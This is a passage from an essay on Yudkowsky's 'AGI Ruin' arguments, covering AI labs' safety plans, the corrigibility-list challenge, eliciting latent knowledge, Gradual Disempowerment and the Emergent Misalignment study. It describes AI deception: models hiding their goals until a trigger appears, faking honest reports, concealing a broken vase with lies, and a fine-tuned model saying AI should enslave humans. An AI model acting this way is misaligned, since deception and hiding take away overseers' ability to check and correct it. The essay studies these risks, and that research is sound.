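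The plan also leaves little time. In the scenario, as Mowshowitz describes it, the American government adopts a strategy in 2029, about a year before the authors would otherwise expect superintelligence. Asked in the comments how the team's forecasts had changed, one author gave a median of 2028 or 2029 without specifying the milestone. If the milestone was superintelligence, the treaty would more likely than not come too late.

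The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A either. Greenblatt says it isn't likely to happen, though he thinks a partial version would still help. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it is still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

### What passes the test

The companies' plans and Plan A are all written and public. Yudkowsky's other requirements separate them better, if "early enough" means in time to be carried out and not decades ago:

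| Plan | Early enough? | Main hole | Adopted by those who must carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–23 | Set a deadline of mid-2027 | AI helpers may speed up AGI as much as alignment | Yes, until OpenAI dissolved the team |
| DeepMind, 2023–25 | Only if AI improves gradually | A model may become deceptive before the tests catch it | In part; the 2023 slides had no official endorsement |
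| Anthropic, 2023–26 | Only if the checks keep pace with the models | The checks rely on models being poor at hiding | Yes |
| "AI 2040: Plan A" | By about a year, on its authors' forecast | Algorithms are harder to control than chips; the AIs' alignment work may be wrong | No |

The companies can carry out their own plans, but those plans leave open what happens if the methods fail. Kokotajlo's team has explored that question in much more depth but can't make anyone follow its answer. Yudkowsky's surviving world needs a single plan that answers the question and that its writers can carry out.

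The first two requirements have also become easy to meet. In 2022 Yudkowsky complained that companies hadn't bothered to write even a pretend plan. Now that campaigners, graders and journalists ask for plans, a company has good reason to publish one even if it doesn't intend to follow it, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether it does. If a plan states in advance which test result would make the company stop, outsiders have something to check, as long as the company also publishes the result.

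## Whether researchers must find the dangers for themselves

### The case for the test

Readers found holes in the published plans within days, but many were versions of objections that people in the field already knew. The unprompted-discovery test is about holes that nobody has pointed out yet.

Suppose a researcher designs an AI that is meant to be safe, and fixes each flaw a critic names until the critic can name no more. Yudkowsky expects his own list of flaws to contain mistakes, and nobody else has offered a complete one, so the design probably still has flaws that the critic missed. The researcher has given no sign of being able to find them before the first critical try.

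Yudkowsky took this way of thinking from computer security. He explained it in two dialogues from November 2017, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, in which an expert called Coral advises a developer called Amber. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. A paranoid designer who worries that somebody will steal the password file guards it more heavily. A designer with security mindset tries not to rely on the file staying secret, and stores only scrambled versions of the passwords, from which a thief can't easily work out the originals. This also protects users against thefts nobody has imagined. The designer aims for a short argument that the system is safe, based on as few assumptions as possible.

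But the password example supports only part of the test. Scrambling passwords is now standard practice, and a programmer can do it without Coral's talents. Security needs some people who find new attacks and many more who apply the known defences competently.

### Other people's lists

In disagreement 27 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano denies that other people's failure to write Yudkowsky's list shows they are unlikely to contribute. He sees the list as mostly rhetoric or teaching that collects points people had made before, and he thinks other researchers had no particular reason to write it. He also thinks it reflects Yudkowsky's interests more than any objective ranking of what matters, and that people were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties elsewhere.

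His example is a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded. The problem is how to get an AI to tell people what it knows when they can't check for themselves. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners would see nothing wrong, even if the AI knew the diamond was gone.

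Christiano counts at least ten difficulties in the report that are as severe as the 20 or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half overlap with Yudkowsky's, and he thinks the others are, if anything, more important. One of the ten arises even if people make no mistakes in training. An AI that understands the world well already has a model of how people judge things. When its trainers reward it for correct answers, reusing that model to predict what a person would say may be easier than learning to report what it knows. Both methods give the same answers as long as people judge correctly, but they give different answers when something would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most.

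Another of the ten concerns a possible remedy. Predicting a person's answer may take longer than answering honestly, so developers might favour AIs that answer quickly. But the resulting AI may itself search for a method of answering, and the time it spends searching also counts. The quickest option overall may then be a slow method that is easy to find, in which case the pressure for speed would no longer favour honesty.

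Christiano was citing his own organisation's work, and he didn't say which of the ten he considered new. But Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), had also raised something close to the second difficulty in the comments on *AGI Ruin*. It was one of five concerns, given off the top of his head, that he thought Yudkowsky had left out. Another was that training an AI on deliberately difficult cases can never rule out deception, because a deceptive AI could behave well until it saw something it could recognise but its trainers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a very large number.

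Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to turn the five into a post and to keep going for as long as he could. He also said he had been trying to list difficulties more central than those. Christiano's complaint applies here too, because people who disagree about which difficulties are central will also disagree about who has found them.

Hubinger had also matched many of Yudkowsky's points to earlier publications. The 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization" explains how a trained AI might come to pursue a goal different from the one its trainers rewarded, and hide the difference. Another reader, trying to state Yudkowsky's side, agreed that little on the list was new but took his real complaint to be that nobody else was finding things to add. This reader admired the 2019 paper but remembered it as "prompted", and imagined that Yudkowsky saw it as a publishable version of an idea he already had.

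The same reader doubted that Yudkowsky had worked everything out from nothing either, because that didn't quite fit his autobiographical essays. In them he describes wanting for years to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, because he believed anything so intelligent would also be moral. He would have failed the test in the late 1990s. People may therefore be able to acquire the ability he describes, even if nobody knows how to teach it.

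Yudkowsky also made his test impossible to repeat by publishing the list, because no newcomer can now show that they would have written it unprompted. People can still be tested on whether they can find additions to the list, and Hubinger's five and ARC's ten are attempts to do that by people who knew the earlier work.

### What silence shows

The test also depends on the premise that anyone able to write the list would probably have shown that they could by 2022. One commenter under Christiano's post had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, and was pleased that much of it matched Christiano's. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. He wondered whether people had been afraid of how others would receive their objections until Christiano posted his, and said that people who think they have solutions should talk.

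Someone who replied to him was holding back a document on how people form their values. Perhaps ten readers had understood it so far, and the writer worried that a poor first version would make others dismiss the idea. This is close to the exception Yudkowsky had allowed for people who know something but can't write it up. The first commenter instead said that other researchers hadn't written rival lists because they didn't think such a list was especially helpful and so hadn't made it a priority.

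In point 41, Yudkowsky treats finding the mistakes in his analysis as the same ability as producing it. So by his own standard, a private list of disagreements counts as an attempt, even though it isn't a list of dangers. He had no way of knowing that the list existed, and nobody knows how many other such documents people had on their computers. The lack of published ones is therefore weaker evidence than he took it to be.

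The first commenter also found it "insane" to think that people can't make progress on alignment unless they discovered the problem themselves. Nobody asks this of climate researchers. One of the eight respondents in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* thought that any existing research field contradicts this idea. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that such people can't contribute. It does less to show that their contributions would be enough, because climate researchers don't have to succeed on a first critical try.

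Point 39 was among the points the DeepMind team disagreed with most. The team explained that most of them didn't think a person had to generate all the arguments to make progress. But the summary that some respondents rated covered only Yudkowsky's failure to understand or teach the ability. One respondent marked the point unclear because it didn't address whether other people have the ability or can teach it better. The others seem to have been rejecting the requirement in point 41.

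The team was divided on point 41. One respondent mostly agreed, but thought reading the list could be one of several things that together produce real alignment research. Another said they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had. They thought the list added little to what already existed, "except inasmuch as it shocks people into action". The only published comment on point 40, about hiring geniuses, was "Not sure (what have we tried?)".

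### The corrigibility challenge

The top-rated comment on *AGI Ruin* said many other people could have written such a list. When somebody asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't challenged them to do it, he thought such tests persuade nobody, and said he would fail many tests of things other people find easy. He set one anyway in June 2022, in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*.

Yudkowsky was co-writing a story involving dath ilan, a fictional civilisation much more careful than ours. His next tag, or turn in the story, would list the principles of corrigibility that dath ilan's experts would use to build a limited AI in an emergency. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down even if they have built it slightly wrong. Yudkowsky asked readers to write a better list before he published his, which he expected to do in a day or so. He gave four examples of such principles, including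 low impact (the AI should change as little as possible) and myopia (it should care only about the near future), and said that as far as he knew he had invented every principle of this kind except two.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote down 15 ideas in about 40 minutes. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a later explanation of his list, notes that he was writing in Yudkowsky's frame rather than his own. One idea was to penalise the AI if someone could use its exact state to predict the state of distant things, such as an asteroid or the far side of the Earth. An AI that dismantled the asteroid for metal would receive a heavy penalty, because its state would then reveal a lot about the asteroid's.

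John Wentworth, another researcher, spent two or three hours on a longer answer. He wanted the AI to confine its effects and even its reasoning to a small region of space and time, and to stop with an informative error message at any sign of trouble. He admitted that a system following all his principles probably wouldn't do anything useful at first. Lauro Langosco suggested that an AI should aim for no more than, say, a 99 per cent chance of completing its task, since pushing for the last fraction could justify extreme measures. Someone else focused on special hardware, restricted networks and switches to cut the power. Another reader used text generated by an OpenAI model for part of an answer, but did not recommend the result.

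Christiano declined to write a list, which he thought was the wrong way to approach the subject, and predicted that judging the answers would come down to taste. Instead, he explained why corrigibility might be a natural category. Suppose you ask an AI to clean your house and it breaks a vase. It could tell you, clear up without telling you, make a clumsy attempt to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that you never find out. You would rate each of the first three options lower than the one before, but you would give the fourth top marks because you wouldn't know anything had gone wrong. Highly rated behaviours therefore fall into two groups, honest ones and successful deceptions, with a gap between them. Christiano thought the real task was to understand this gap, though he couldn't define it precisely enough to build on. One reader said his comment gave a better intuition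 for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read.

Nobody set criteria in advance or posted formal grades in the thread, though one reader hoped for grades from Yudkowsky and Christiano. Another reply called Kulveit's list the best so far. Yudkowsky's own version is *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. A reader who compared it with Kulveit's and Wentworth's attempts found none clearly better and attributed most of the difference to taste, as Christiano had predicted.

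The exercise is weak evidence on either side. Yudkowsky chose a subject he had thought about for years, gave others a day or two, and could not reach people who were too busy to reply. He prompted all the answers and supplied examples, so the exercise could not show whether anybody would have thought of the subject alone. The readers who judged the answers also knew who had written them. At most, the results are evidence against the idea that nobody else can produce principles of this kind when asked.

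The replies may be more informative than the lists, because people looked for flaws there without being asked. Kulveit had proposed an AI whose ultimate goal was to stop existing, and whose simplest way to achieve that was to complete its task. A reader objected that a powerful AI with this goal might destroy the world so that nobody could ever rebuild it. Someone else wanted the AI to keep the world close to how it would have been without the AI. Someone replied that an AI could ignore every order until its owner gave up and did the job by hand, which would count as complete success on that measure. Yudkowsky expects key people in a surviving world to raise objections like these, though here the objectors were usually criticizing somebody else's idea.

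### Two dangers from 2025

Two papers published in early 2025 are a better test, because nobody had asked their authors to compete with Yudkowsky. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without any AI plotting to take over. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI gradually takes over these roles, the institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens' cooperation less, as some oil-rich governments already do. The losses can also reinforce one another, since companies that need fewer workers can use their wealth to change the laws.

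The authors identified this danger by argument, without a catastrophe or even a clear experiment to prompt them. It differs from the hostile takeover at the centre of "AGI Ruin". The authors had read widely in the field, and Christiano had described a similar slow loss of control in 2019, so they would fail the strictest version of the test. But they had learned the known dangers from others and still developed another in detail, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that finding new dangers requires an ability to start from nothing. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that this danger is less central than his, or that governments would notice it in time. No experiment has settled whether the argument is right, which tends to be the case for dangers found by argument.

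*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, reports an effect they found by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Some of the models they had trained on narrow habits gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions. To investigate, they further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. On eight selected questions about other things, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent.

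The researchers varied the training examples to find out why. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change, which seems to depend on the model giving it to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to predict the results, and most did not anticipate them. Yudkowsky said publicly that he wouldn't have predicted the outcome either. He thought it might be good news, since it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked to one another.

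The episode is a fair argument for waiting for experimental evidence, the habit Yudkowsky complains about in point 43. An inexpensive experiment on a model too weak to do much harm revealed something that people had missed in years of argument, and control experiments then narrowed down the cause. But the episode also gives him grounds for worry, because if specialists were surprised by a model they could examine at leisure, stronger models will probably surprise them too, and after a failed first critical try nobody would be left to run the controls. The researchers' alertness also deserves some credit, since people interested only in the models' self-descriptions might have ignored the strange answers.

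### Some researchers or all of them

Yudkowsky conflates the claim that the field needs some people who can find dangers unprompted with the claim that every core researcher must be able to. The case for the first claim is strong if the first critical try is as unforgiving as he says, because somebody has to find the flaws that no list includes. The second claim doesn't follow, since a researcher without this ability could still build tools, run experiments or solve a problem that somebody else has found.

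A group can make up for its members' limits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a design has 50 fatal flaws and that an outstanding critic has a 90 per cent chance of spotting each one. This critic has only about a half per cent chance of finding all 50. Twenty ordinary critics, each with a 20 per cent chance of spotting any given flaw, have about a 56 per cent chance of finding every flaw between them if they work independently, and 40 have about a 99 per cent chance. On these assumptions, many moderately vigilant people would be more useful to a surviving world than one Yudkowsky, which fits his own description in point 43 better than the requirement in point 41.

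The assumption that critics find flaws independently is the weak part. Researchers who learned the subject from the same few lists will tend to miss the same things, and if even one of the 50 flaws is visible only to people with the rare ability, adding ordinary critics won't reveal it. People who work out the dangers for themselves are less likely to share these blind spots, which is a better reason to value them than any supposed inability of the others to contribute.

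It also changes the argument about geniuses in point 40. Yudkowsky is probably right that any particular genius would lack a rare ability. But if the field needs only a few people who have it, and one brilliant recruit in 50 does, hiring 50 gives about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one, and would cost $250 million at his price of $5 million each. His stronger objection is that the funders couldn't tell which recruit had the ability. They could at least ask each recruit for a danger that nobody has listed, and see whether other people's experiments support it.
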